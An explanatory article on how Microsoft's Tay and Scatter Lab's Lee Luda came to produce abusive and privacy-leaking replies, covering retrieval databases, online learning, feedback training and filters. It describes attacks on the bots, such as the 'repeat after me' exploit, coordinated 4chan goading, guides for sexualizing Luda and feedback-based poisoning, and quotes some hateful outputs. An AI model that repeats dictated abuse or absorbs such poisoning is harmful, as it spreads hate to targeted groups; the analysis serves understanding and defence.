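# Chatbots that learned abusive behavior from their users, from Tay to Lee Luda

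## How human talk gets into a chatbot's replies

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, with the profile of an American woman aged 18 to 24. Tay soon began posting racist and abusive tweets, and Microsoft took it offline after sixteen hours (Neff and Nagy, *Talking to Bots*, 2016). The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, or Iruda, a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020, and suspended it on January 12, 2021 (Chea, *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, 2021). Lee Luda's replies had included offensive remarks about women and lesbians and, as Kim (2021) reported, people's names, addresses and bank account numbers.

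The short explanation for both Tay and Lee Luda is that the bot learned from its users. That can mean at least five things, which differ in who might later see an abusive sentence and in what a company has to do to remove it.

### Why the bots talked like young people

Developers of social chatbots usually give them a *persona*, a fixed character with an age, a gender, interests and a way of talking. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft did this for XiaoIce, the Chinese bot whose technology Tay inherited. A consistent character sets users' expectations and, over time, earns their trust. Without one, a model trained on many people's conversations gives answers that don't fit a single character. In one of the paper's examples, a bot gives its age as 16, then as 18 when the user rephrases the question,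 while XiaoIce always gives its age as 18.

Microsoft's team used data to choose an 18-year-old girl as its chatbot's persona. It collected the conversations of millions of users and labelled each user as "desired" or not, depending on whether the conversations contained inappropriate requests, swearing or bullying. Most of the desired users were young women. For Tay, the reason given on the bot's About page was that 18- to 24-year-olds were the dominant users of mobile chat services in the United States, as quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*. Kim Jong-youn, Scatter Lab's chief executive, told Chea that the aim of building Luda was to offer lonely people a friend who accepts them as they are.

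Companies also had a commercial interest in casual chat. XiaoIce's developers measured success by the average number of turns in a session, which had reached 23, and they observed that skills for completing tasks often shorten a session. Tay had a research purpose as well. Microsoft hoped people would help the bot learn while having fun chatting with it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016).

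This kind of chat is hard to write by hand. Earlier bots ran mostly on hand-written rules and worked well only in narrow settings. Tay's staff included improvisational comedians, but the bot drew mainly on anonymized public data. To sound like a young person, a bot needs many examples of what young people have said, and its developers use the persona to choose among them. Microsoft kept only stored replies that fitted XiaoIce's character, and Scatter Lab stocked Luda with messages by women in their twenties. Messages that fit a persona's age and gender can still be vile.

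### Five routes from speech to reply

Developers normally start by training a model on conversations that they collected in bulk before launch. For XiaoIce's reply generator, Microsoft chose the model's parameters θ so as to maximize

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p_\theta(R_i \mid Q_i)$$

where Q is a message, R is the reply that followed it in the data, and M is the number of such pairs. (The full version adds inputs that describe the user's mood and the bot's persona.) Training of this sort makes a reply more probable after the message it once followed, and after similar messages. A model picks up general habits of speech this way, bad habits included. The five routes come on top of that shared groundwork, and each can carry something more specific from a person into a reply.

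The crudest way for human talk to enter a reply is *repetition on command*, where the bot repeats a sentence because a user told it to. Tay did this with a white supremacist slogan. The system need not store anything beyond the ordinary record of the chat, and it does not change, so the next user talks to exactly the same bot. Other people see the sentence only if the bot posts publicly, as it does on Twitter, where the sentence appears under the bot's name.

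In *conditioning on context*, the model stays the same, but its reply depends on the text it is given. XiaoIce's working memory starts each session empty, and every turn adds the user's message, the reply, and labels for the people, things and feelings that came up. Software uses this memory to fill gaps in later messages. After some talk about the singer Ashin, for example, it rewrites "I don't like him" as "I don't like Ashin" before looking for an answer. Some bots also carry a few facts from one session to the next. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* explained at the launch that Tay could track a user's nickname, gender, favorite food, ZIP code and relationship status, and that users could delete the resulting profile. Such memory normally affects only the person it came from. One user's words reach another through context when both share it, as in a group thread, or when the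 bot fetches public posts before it answers.

A *retrieval chatbot* answers by choosing a sentence from a *response database* instead of composing a new one, and a person often wrote that sentence. XiaoIce's database held pairs of messages and replies, some from public websites and some from the bot's own chats with users. The chats alone had supplied more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. When a user wrote something, the system searched for similar messages, retrieved up to 400 candidate replies and ranked them. By the time of the paper describing XiaoIce, 70 percent of the bot's replies came from its own past conversations, so a reply it had sent once could be stored and sent again.

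The database can grow without any change to the model. The system uses the message in each stored pair only to find an answer, but it can show the reply to a stranger word for word. When that reply contains someone's stored words or personal details, the result is called *verbatim leakage*. The person who wrote it may never have talked to the bot. Luda's response database held about 100 million messages from KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, which summarizes the privacy regulator's decision.

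*Online learning* means updating a chatbot from its conversations while it is in use. One version adds users' sentences, as they arrive, to the store from which the bot retrieves its answers. The other adjusts the model's parameters in much the same way as training before launch, but with data from whoever is chatting. Either way, one user's words can affect what the bot tells everyone else, possibly within minutes and before any employee has read them. This had caused trouble before Tay. NDTV recalled Bot or Not?, a 2014 guessing game whose bot learned from its earlier conversations and began to go wrong after the game spread on Reddit.

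The last route, *training on user feedback*, adjusts a model so that its replies win more approval from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The developer logs real conversations with a yes-or-no signal for each turn, trains a second model (a *reward model*) to predict that signal, and then trains the chatbot to score well on the prediction alongside other goals such as helpfulness and safety. The chatbot learns to produce the kind of reply that people liked, so the users' own words may never appear in its replies. Even so, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user with no special access can use ratings to change a model's answers for all users.

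Developers therefore have reason to be selective about user feedback. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes asking users to compare two replies, estimating from their choices how attentive each user is, and dropping the careless ones. The guidelines for human checkers in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) separate feedback that should change the model for everyone, such as a user pointing out wrong arithmetic, from personal preferences such as "Make it shorter." Acting on one person's preference could make the replies worse for other people.

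### One sentence, five routes

Suppose that a user types "People from Eastmere are vermin" to a chatbot. Eastmere is an invented town.

If a user writes "repeat after me" and then a sentence, the bot repeats the sentence. In a private chat, only that user sees it unless they publish a screenshot. On a public account, every follower can see it. The company doesn't need to retrain the bot and can delete the post, but it can't delete copies that others have made.

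If the sentence is only in the conversation, it can affect the replies that follow. Asked for a joke about neighbors, the bot may produce one about Eastmere. The effect ends with the session unless the system has longer-term memory. The log remains until the company deletes it. Microsoft's terms for Tay allowed it to keep anonymized conversations for up to a year. Keeping a log does not by itself make the bot repeat the sentence, but the sentence remains available for later training.

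Whether a retrieval bot repeats a user's insult depends largely on whether the developer stored it as a message or a reply. Suppose the bot asked a user about the neighbors, the user answered "People from Eastmere are vermin", and the developer saved the question as the message and the insult as the reply. Months later, somebody else asks the bot about its neighbors and gets the same insult, with no sign of who wrote it. To remove it, the developer must find and delete that entry and any copies. If the database was also used to train a model, as XiaoIce's was, deleting the entry doesn't change the model. Scatter Lab faced both problems and decided to discard Luda's database and the trained conversation model, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

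If the developer updates the model's parameters every hour from that hour's chats, there is no longer an entry to delete, because the sentence has slightly shifted a very large set of parameters. Other users may get an insult about Eastmere in words that nobody typed, or an insult about a neighboring town. The developer can restore a copy of the model from before the update, losing whatever else it has learned since, or train it again without the sentence.

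Research on *machine unlearning* looks for ways to reach the same result with less computation. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual standard, which is that the model should be indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data. In the example, if two hundred other users typed much the same thing about Eastmere, a model that meets this standard for the one deleted sentence will still have learned the insult from the others.

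Training on feedback requires a rated reply as well as the user's sentence. Suppose the bot answers the sentence with "Ha, so true" and the user presses thumbs-up. The next round of training then makes that sort of agreement a little more likely, and users who have never heard of Eastmere may find the bot readier to go along with contempt for some other group. To undo this, the developer has to delete the rating, retrain the reward model that learned to predict such ratings, and then retrain the chatbot that learned from the reward model. A developer would probably wait for the next scheduled round, since one rating among millions hardly justifies the cost. That would be a poor reason to wait if many users were giving such replies a thumbs-up.

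### Where a filter can sit

A *filter* is any rule or classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) that removes material. It can be applied in three places.

The first way human talk gets into a chatbot's replies is through its training data and, if it has one, its database of responses. Microsoft removed pairs from XiaoIce's database that contained personal information, inappropriate content or spelling mistakes, and said that its team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" the public data behind Tay. Such filtering happens before the bot answers anyone. It doesn't stop a bot from repeating a user's words on command, which requires no training.

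A filter can also check the user's message when it arrives. If the filter recognizes the Eastmere sentence as abuse, it can block all five routes at once, because the bot then doesn't repeat, answer or store the sentence. It can't stop an abusive sentence that entered the database from somewhere else.

The last place to check for abuse is the bot's reply, just before it is sent, because human talk from every route passes through that point. Scatter Lab added a list of banned words there after a pilot with about 2,000 people. But the filter has to recognize abuse in any form, and a reply like "Ha, so true" can endorse an abusive message without containing a word anyone would ban.

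Outside accounts differed on how abuse got into Tay's replies. A contemporary post on Ftrain described a bot that copied bits of users' input into a database of stock phrases and later repeated them to other people. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* described the bot as refining its conversational model from users' responses. Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* mentioned a reported "repeat after me" function but said some of the worst tweets were the bot's own output. Luda's stored sentences, by contrast, came from private messages that people had written to someone they knew.

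## Tay: what Microsoft's bot repeated and what it learned on Twitter

Outside accounts of Tay differ largely because Microsoft never publicly explained how the bot worked. Reporters and bloggers had the tweets, some promotional text and three short statements from the company, and guessed at the rest. Many of the worst tweets are easy to explain because the user's command is visible in the thread. Others, including two of the best known, still have several possible explanations.

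### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft built Tay partly for research and partly for entertainment. The bot's website, quoted by Snopes (2016), gave the purpose as research on "conversational understanding". A Microsoft researcher on the project, quoted by Neff and Nagy, called it "really designed to be entertainment". People could talk to Tay on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. It told jokes, shared horoscopes, played Two Truths and a Lie, and commented on selfies.

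Tay posted its first tweet, a long "hello" to the world with a globe emoji, at 8:14 a.m. Eastern time on March 23, according to Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*. Reporters who tried the bot that day found it funny, confusing and sometimes rude. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) reproduced an exchange in which Tay hinted that it liked marijuana. The article appeared at 2:46 p.m., before most of the trouble, so some of the risqué humor was probably built in.

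Around 2 p.m. someone shared Tay's account on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. The thread drew 315 replies. Users posted screenshots of their attempts to get Tay to discuss Hitler, Gamergate (a harassment campaign against women in video games) and the board's other favorite subjects. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that reviewed these threads hour by hour, described the early goading as more or less random. The goading got plenty of laughs, but the blog reported no sign that it had corrupted the bot. At 4:50 p.m. (apparently Pacific time), a user discovered that Tay would post whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later another user posted instructions on /pol/.

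By the end of the evening, Tay's account had praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and wished feminists dead. One tweet used a sexual slur against Zoë Quinn, a game developer and longtime target of Gamergate, who posted a screenshot of it. Microsoft's staff deleted many of the tweets and may also have changed Tay's answers while it was still running. Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post noticed nearly identical replies condemning Gamergate and took them as a sign of editing.

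At about midnight the account signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". Tay's first and last tweets that day were about sixteen hours and six minutes apart, according to the posting times encoded in their ID numbers.

Neff and Nagy report that Tay posted more than 93,000 tweets. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) and several other sources report more than 96,000. Neff and Nagy looked at the account at the end of April, after Microsoft had deleted tweets, which may explain the gap. Either figure averages nearly a hundred tweets a minute, too many for any staff to read before they were posted.

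Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized on March 25 in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Tay came back online five days later. Microsoft told CNBC that it had put the bot online by accident during testing (Fortune, 2016). Tay posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. According to Know Your Meme, it posted 4,200 tweets in fifteen minutes. Microsoft then took Tay offline again and made the account private.

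The second failure could have happened without malicious users teaching Tay anything. The line about resting reads like a stock reply to users who write too quickly, and the software had got stuck repeating it. Tay also posted a joke that day about smoking marijuana in front of the police, but it had been posting marijuana jokes since the afternoon of its launch.

### What Microsoft disclosed about the design

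Microsoft named the materials that went into Tay, mainly anonymized public data and lines by comedians, but it didn't explain how the bot used them. It never specified which public data it used, which New America criticized because outsiders couldn't check the data for bias. On launch day, Vanian noted that Microsoft hadn't said which AI techniques it was using.

The best clue to how Tay produced its sentences is its relation to XiaoIce. Neff and Nagy explain that both bots used "conversation scenarios". People often repeat the same conversations, such as those about the weather, and many of these are already online for the software to store and search. XiaoIce's developers claimed that their stored scenarios covered 51 percent of common human conversations. If Tay, like XiaoIce, worked mostly by retrieval, many of its sentences came from what people had written before March 23, not from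 the trolls on Twitter.

Most people who believed that Tay learned from the trolls relied on a promise from its website: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". The rest of the sentence said that the experience could then be more personalized for the user. The Microsoft researcher Kati London made nearly the same promise in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, quoted more of her statement, in which she said Tay would learn to speak to "you" in a way that was "more appropriate and more relevant".

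London's widely quoted sentence doesn't support Walker's conclusion that Tay drew on racist remarks when it answered other people. London was describing a bot that adapts to the person it is talking to. Microsoft could do that with Tay's profile of each user, without letting one person's words affect its replies to anyone else. According to a comment on Product Hunt, the website told users that Tay might use their data to search on their behalf, but that too is a service to the same user. Tay may still have learned from some users what to say to others, but Microsoft hadn't promised that in London's sentence.

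Microsoft's statements after the failure suggested different explanations. The first, on March 24, came closest to confirming online learning. Microsoft said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", and added that those responses reflected how some people were talking to it. But a press office can use "learns" loosely about any machine learning product. In a second statement, which WBOI (2016) carried, a spokesperson no longer mentioned learning and accused some users of abusing Tay's "commenting skills", which could mean its ability to reply at all or its game of commenting on people's photographs.

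Lee's apology gave a third description. In the passage reprinted by Mind Matters (2018), he wrote that people had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He didn't name the vulnerability, but his wording fits one badly protected feature better than a bot that absorbed whatever anyone told it, which would have been open to abuse in general. The "repeat after me" feature is the obvious candidate, though Microsoft didn't confirm it.

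The Future of Life Institute (2016), discussing who is responsible for Tay, used "opacity" for this sort of situation, in which a company can keep an AI system's inner workings secret and outsiders may be unable to infer them from what the system does.

### Posts that users dictated

In one exchange published by BuzzFeed News, a user tried to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark, and Tay replied that it wasn't one to comment on such issues. The user then started the "repeat after me" game and supplied the remark, which Tay posted. BuzzFeed's reporter wrote that many of the most glaring examples followed this pattern.

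The exchange suggests that trolls had not taught Tay hate speech, although he also used it to illustrate how they had. When the bot produced its own answer, it avoided the subject. It posted the remark only when the user dictated it. Showing that Tay had learned from the dictation would require a later reply, to a different question, that contained the remark or something like it.

The blog post Exploring Possibility Space first claimed that sentences users dictated to Tay entered its language system, where the bot could recombine them and use them on other people. An update withdrew this claim after a search found no evidence that Tay had used the dictated text again. Tay apparently repeated it once, on command, and trolls then spread the result through retweets and screenshots. A cropped screenshot shows only Tay's sentence, so anyone who saw one would naturally think the bot had come up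 with it.

Bots can repeat offensive text without any machine learning. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, recalled that in 2015 Coca-Cola ran a bot that retweeted messages from fans, and that Gawker Media got it to post extracts from *Mein Kampf*.

The origin of Tay's command is less clear. Peter Bright, in a post-mortem for Ars Technica, left open whether Microsoft had built it in or Tay had picked it up. The blogger argued that it was built in, because software that produces chatty replies is generally bad at following an order exactly, and Tay followed this one exactly. That seems right, since a habit learned from examples would sometimes have failed or changed the words.

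*Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016) notes that free rule files for an older chatbot, ALICE, contained entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this". It infers that Microsoft used ALICE's rules, or a similar collection, and neglected to remove these entries. When the author tried a public version of ALICE, "repeat after me" produced only three dots, and the bot returned the user's words only after "repeat this". The test shows that chatbots had long had rules of this kind, but it is weak evidence of where Tay's came from. The author had no access to Tay's code and acknowledged that the claims might be wrong.

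The command may well have been a feature Microsoft wanted rather than a leftover. BuzzFeed's reporter called it a game, and Ingram pointed out that SmarterChild, a much older chatbot, also repeated users' statements to keep them talking. Microsoft may not have thought hard enough about what people would do with it.

Users supplied only the picture for Tay's captioned photographs. If someone sent a picture of a face, Tay could circle the face and post a message over it. People sent Hitler's picture, and Tay returned it with a caption about his "swagger", which would be harmless on a photograph of almost anyone else. According to *TayAndYou*, a post on the machine learning blog Smerity.com, the feature had only a small number of captions, so users could keep sending pictures until one of the captions became offensive next to the face.

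This is conditioning on context, where the context is a picture instead of text. A filter that checked only the captions would not have flagged them.

Nobody has published a count of how many of Tay's offensive tweets were dictated by users. The Verge's report, preserved in the AI Incident Database, said that anybody could make the bot repeat their words by telling it to "repeat after me," but that some of its stranger remarks were unprompted.

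### Replies that nobody dictated

A user asked Tay, "Did the Holocaust happen?" Tay answered "it was made up" and added a clapping emoji. In a conversation that had been unremarkable until then, someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". There is no sign in either case that the user had asked Tay to repeat anything.

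Most accounts attribute such replies to online learning. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) cites the Gervais answer as an example of language that Tay had absorbed from the trolls and then repeated unprompted. Know Your Meme likewise reported that Tay began bringing up /pol/'s themes with people who hadn't mentioned them. Ftrain described copied stock phrases, a more mechanical version of the same idea.

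The timing and subject matter support this explanation. Users sent Tay hundreds of messages about Hitler during the afternoon and evening, and Tay made remarks about Hitler, at least once to a person who had asked about something else. But these accounts rest on Tay's output, and none of them traces a particular sentence from a troll's message to a reply to a stranger.

*TayAndYou* gave the main rival explanation, arguing that Tay "was toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet" because Microsoft had trained it on toxic public posts, and that it may have done no online learning at all. The post's best evidence is a witty reply from Tay that has the same words as a tweet from a month earlier. It claims that most of the replies that got attention, clever or offensive, were also near-copies of older material.

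The matching pair is good evidence that Tay could reproduce sentences from before its launch. This fits what Microsoft disclosed about conversation scenarios, and it would explain why some tweets read like jokes that a person had polished. One of these, quoted by Neff and Nagy, apologized for being slow and then said the Moon landings were a hoax. But the pair is only one example, and the reply was witty rather than hateful. To support its claim about the offensive tweets, the post would need to list them with their originals, which it doesn't do.

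A commenter on the first Exploring Possibility Space post, who claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft Research, insisted that Tay was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI. This gives some support to the theory that Tay used retrieval, but nobody has verified the commenter's identity.

A simpler explanation for Tay's shortest answers is that the bot may have just supplied stock phrases that fit the question. "It was made up", its answer about the Holocaust, would also suit a question about ghosts, celebrity gossip or the plot of a film. According to The Sociable, when another user asked whether Tay supported genocide, it answered "I do indeed", as an agreeable bot might if asked whether it supported the local football team. In both cases, the offensive content was in the question. New America made the related point that Tay could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and find words that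 went with it, but had no understanding of what the Holocaust was or why people argue about it.

The Gervais answer is harder to explain this way, because the question didn't mention Hitler. *Exploring Possibility Space* suggests that Tay assembled it from a sentence pattern and a set of associated words. If asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have answered that he learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. On this reading, the answer was an ordinary language-generation error that people noticed because it named Hitler.

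Tay may have picked up the association between Hitler and atheism without the trolls. People had brought Hitler into online arguments so often over the decades that there is a joke about it, Godwin's law, which Mind Matters suggested as a possible cause of Tay's remarks. A large collection of public posts would already contain the association. A sentence about Gervais and totalitarianism would also be an odd thing for a troll to plant. If online learning played any part, it probably made Hitler a more likely word in general, but that version of the theory is the hardest to test from outside.

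Tay posted more than 90,000 tweets on its first day, so even if only one in a thousand had been offensive by chance, there would have been more than ninety offensive tweets. Thousands of people were watching for them and shared the worst ones. News reports could therefore have been full of shocking examples even if the bot did not get any worse over the day.

Older data and leading questions can explain the famous replies that users didn't dictate, without assuming anything about Tay beyond what Microsoft had described. On the present evidence, that makes them a better explanation than online learning. Online learning is still possible, though, and Tay may have produced different tweets in different ways.

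### What would settle the question

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what Tay would have answered before the trolls arrived, and about what Microsoft's records would contain.

| Explanation | The same question from a new account, early on launch day | What the records would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Probably a different and harmless answer | Similar sentences from users, shortly before the reply |
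| Retrieval from older data | Much the same answer | A matching sentence from before March 23 |
| Conditioning on a leading question | Much the same answer | The same stock phrase in reply to many harmless questions |

While Tay was online, an outsider could have run a fairly clean test of whether it was learning from its users. One account would tell Tay an invented fact, such as that a town called Eastmere is famous for its purple goats. A second, unconnected account would then ask about Eastmere. If Tay mentioned the goats, it would have carried one user's words to another, since the invented fact could not have come from older data. A single failure would prove little, because the bot might learn slowly or need many repetitions, but hundreds of failures would be strong evidence against online learning.

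None of the contemporary accounts describes a test that put the same questions to Tay in the morning and again in the evening. People who noticed its remarks in the evening generally had no record of its morning answers. A screenshot shows the Holocaust answer at 10:25 p.m., long after the trolling had started. That timing is consistent with online learning, but Tay might have given the same answer that morning. If staff were also editing replies during the day, even a careful comparison of morning and evening answers would be hard to interpret.

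Microsoft deleted many of Tay's tweets, and screenshots are a poor substitute. Exploring Possibility Space suggests that the images in one Business Insider article were pictures trolls had posted on social media rather than captures of the original threads. Such a picture may omit the preceding message, so a reader can't tell whether a user had told Tay to "repeat after me".

The same blog post quotes a developer who wrote on the forum Hacker News that his own chatbot had turned "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. In the logs, he found that one particularly vitriolic person was the source of the bot's hostility toward Asians. He left the bot running to see whether it would recover, and after a few months of conversation with other people it had improved, though it still occasionally said something racist. So a bot of this period could learn abuse from a single user. Microsoft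 could have checked Tay's conversations in the same way, since its terms allowed it to keep them. If it did, it hasn't published what it found.

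## Lee Luda: answering with sentences from private chats

Lee Luda's sentences are much easier to trace than Tay's because South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, investigated Scatter Lab in 2021 and announced where the bot's replies came from. Most of the hateful wording seems to have come from private messages between people who knew each other, some of whom may never have heard of Luda.

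### Twenty days on Facebook Messenger

Scatter Lab had been analyzing people's conversations for years before it built a chatbot. After its founding in 2011, it released several apps that did this, according to Oh in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*. Users of one app, Science of Love, released in 2016, gave it their KakaoTalk conversations with a partner, and it estimated the affection between the two and offered dating advice. Investors including the game company NCSOFT and SoftBank Ventures had put more than 6.4 billion won (around $5 million) into the startup.

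Luda's persona was a student who liked fried chicken and had her own Instagram page. Scatter Lab promoted the bot as everyone's first AI friend. When people asked why the company had chosen a young woman, chief executive Kim Jong-youn said that it was also considering a male chatbot and that the female one had been ready first.

The bot was immediately popular. Daum News' *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* reported 320,000 users and 70 million chats, about 220 per user. Other reports soon put the number of users above 750,000, and Kim wrote that over 80 percent of them were teenagers. Many users were fond of Luda, and Kim Jong-youn told Chea that Scatter Lab received letters after the shutdown from people who missed it. One was from someone whose parents had forgotten a birthday that the bot remembered.

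Other users set out to abuse Luda. On December 30, a week after the launch, a post about sexualizing it appeared on Arca.live, a forum with mostly male users. More guides followed on other boards, with titles such as "How to make Luda a sex slave" and screenshots as proof that the methods worked. Luda had rejected certain keywords from the start, so the guides presumably used other wording.

Kim Jong-youn responded on the company's blog on January 8. He wrote that he had expected the harassment because people had treated the company's earlier services the same way, and that they would do so whether a bot was male or female. He also admitted that a keyword filter can't stop every inappropriate conversation. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) reported his response and his view that Luda, like a person, would need time to socialize properly.

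By then users were also circulating offensive replies from Luda. Asked about lesbians, the bot said it really hated them and found them disgusting. It gave a similar answer about trans people and used a racial slur for Black people, according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021). Kim's report lists pregnant women and disabled people among the bot's other targets.

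Scatter Lab took the bot offline on Monday, January 11, after users had also accused it of revealing personal details. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) gives that date, and Chea's *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages* (2021) also gives Monday. Chea's interview with Kim Jong-youn seven months later gives January 12. Scatter Lab apologized for the discriminatory remarks and did not claim that users had made them up. It said that the remarks did not reflect its views and promised to bring Luda back after an upgrade.

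### Messages for training and messages for replying

Scatter Lab used KakaoTalk messages in two ways, which the regulator treated separately. It trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users of Science of Love and a similar app, Text At. It also put about 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a response database. The Future of Privacy Forum and Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) both describe the regulator's finding that Luda selected a sentence from this database and sent it as a reply.

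News reports often gave the company's rounder figure of 10 billion messages and said that Luda had "learned" from them. The model had, but this description leaves out the database of sentences that Luda used as replies. A reader could easily think that Luda composed its own sentences in the style of the chats.

The model judged which sentence would make a good reply. The most detailed outside description is *이루다 Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a set of slides from a language-processing laboratory at Hanyang University (이루다 is Luda's name in Korean). Scatter Lab started from the design of BERT, a model Google released in 2018. BERT represents text as numbers so that a computer can compare or classify it, and it isn't built to write long passages. Training hides some of the words in a text and adjusts the model until it can predict them.

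Scatter Lab trained its version, Dialogue-BERT, on chat alone. Yoon's slides contrast a Wikipedia passage about Yi Sun-sin, a sixteenth-century admiral, with a chat in which two hungry friends agree to go out for spicy rice cakes. A model trained only on chats like that one did best at small talk. The company had plenty of them, and between 2019 and 2020 it increased the training data from 32 to 400 gigabytes and the model from 100 million to 400 million parameters.

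After this general training, Scatter Lab trained the model further to choose replies. Others used the same two-stage method. Henderson, Vulić and colleagues (2019), for example, proposed training bots that carry out tasks first on large collections of general conversation and then on the subject the bot would handle.

The model learned from the 9.4 billion messages which replies usually follow which messages in a Korean chat, but it took its words from the 100 million in the database. If Scatter Lab had trained the model on the same messages but filled the database with lines by a children's author, Luda would have chosen its replies from those lines. Some of its choices might have been strange, but it could not have called anyone disgusting unless the author had written a line that did.

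### The best-scoring sentence

Retrieval can be written as a short formula. Let *c* be the conversation so far, *D* the response database, and *s*(*c*, *r*) a score for how well the stored sentence *r* would follow *c*. The reply is then

$$r^{*} = \underset{r \in D}{\arg\max}\; s(c, r)$$

which means the sentence in the database with the highest score.

Suppose a user asks, "What do you think of people from Eastmere?", and the database holds only three sentences. Eastmere is the invented town from earlier, and the scores are invented too.

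| Stored reply | What its author was writing about | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I've never been there" | A beach resort | 0.58 |
| "Ugh, I can't stand them" | Her brother's noisy housemates | 0.71 |
| "What time are you coming?" | Dinner | 0.04 |

The bot sends "Ugh, I can't stand them" because that sentence has the highest score, 0.71. A woman once wrote it about the housemates to a friend who knew them and probably sympathized. The user reads it as contempt for a whole town. The program has no record of the housemates and can select a reply without one, since the score only measures how well the words fit the question.

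If the company deletes that sentence, the bot answers "I've never been there" instead, without any retraining. The slides list this as an advantage of retrieval, since developers can filter out bad replies directly. The drawback they list is that everything depends on the database, and someone has to pay to check it. Checking 100 million sentences at five seconds each would take one person about 139,000 hours, or roughly 70 years of full-time work.

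Users can change the result only by changing *c*. If someone complains about Eastmere for five messages before asking the question, the hostile reply's score might rise from 0.71 to 0.9. The database stays the same, so if the next user asks the question without complaining first, the reply's score is 0.71 again.

The real system had to do this quickly with a database some 30 million times larger. Scatter Lab's engineers were studying the problem well before the launch. In a company seminar, *Multi-Turn Response Selection for Chatbots with Deep Attention Matching Network*, Baek (2019) presented a method that chooses a reply based on several turns of a conversation instead of just the last message. The following February, Scatter Lab's *Poly-encoders* (2020) compared ways of computing the score. A *cross-encoder* processes the conversation and a candidate reply together, which is accurate but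 too slow for a live product. A *bi-encoder* converts each into numbers separately and compares the results. It is less accurate but much faster, because the company can convert the stored sentences in advance. A *poly-encoder* is a compromise between the two.

Both seminars reviewed other researchers' work, so on their own they show only what interested the company, but Yoon's slides connect them to Luda. An early version of the bot followed the design of XiaoIce. A later one searched the database for sentences whose meaning suited the conversation, then ranked them with a poly-encoder, using up to ten turns of context. The public probably used this later version, since the slides date its model to 2020, but they don't confirm it.

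The slides give sample scores for an earlier form of the model. For the message "What shall we eat tonight?", the suggestion of black bean noodles gets 0.9, "Wow, haha, me too!" gets 0.6, and "Well…" gets 0.01. The model scores a definite answer much higher than an evasive one, which makes for better conversation about dinner. But an evasive answer would have been much better than the reply Luda gave on the subject of lesbians.

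Later training may have strengthened this preference. According to the slides, Scatter Lab tuned the final ranking with "SSA" labels. The abbreviation probably stands for *sensibleness and specificity average*, a measure Google introduced for its chatbot Meena. Human raters judge whether a reply makes sense and whether it is specific to the conversation. "I really hate them" makes sense after a question about a group of people and is more specific than "I don't know," so training on those two criteria would not teach a system to avoid it.

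Staff cleaned the database by removing duplicates, poor sentences and replies that didn't suit Luda's persona. But a cruel remark by a 22-year-old woman would still fit the age and style of that persona, a 20-year-old woman.

### Where the hostility came from

The regulator described the contents of the database but didn't publish the sentence behind each offensive reply. The replies give some clues, because the stored sentences contributed more to some than to others.

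Daum News reported an exchange in which a user asked whether Luda meant that women's rights weren't important, and the bot answered, "I personally think so". Sentences like that must appear in thousands of harmless conversations, perhaps about a restaurant or a haircut. As with Tay's "I do indeed", the reply may have been contemptuous only because of the question it answered.

Another user asked what Luda would do if it were disabled, and it replied, "I'd rather die". People also say this about exams, early mornings and meeting a former boyfriend. Whoever wrote the stored sentence may have been saying something cruel about disability, but she may equally well have been talking about something ordinary.

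"I really hate them" is a harder case. The person who wrote it certainly felt hatred, but the sentence doesn't say who or what they hated. As reassurance about privacy, Scatter Lab told Koo that the database consisted of individual, independent sentences. That also means the sentence was stored without the message before it, which would have shown whether "them" meant lesbians or something else.

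The racial slur is different because, if the user hadn't typed it first, somebody had written that word in a private chat and Scatter Lab had stored it. The original message couldn't have been innocent, although its writer may have been quoting someone else.

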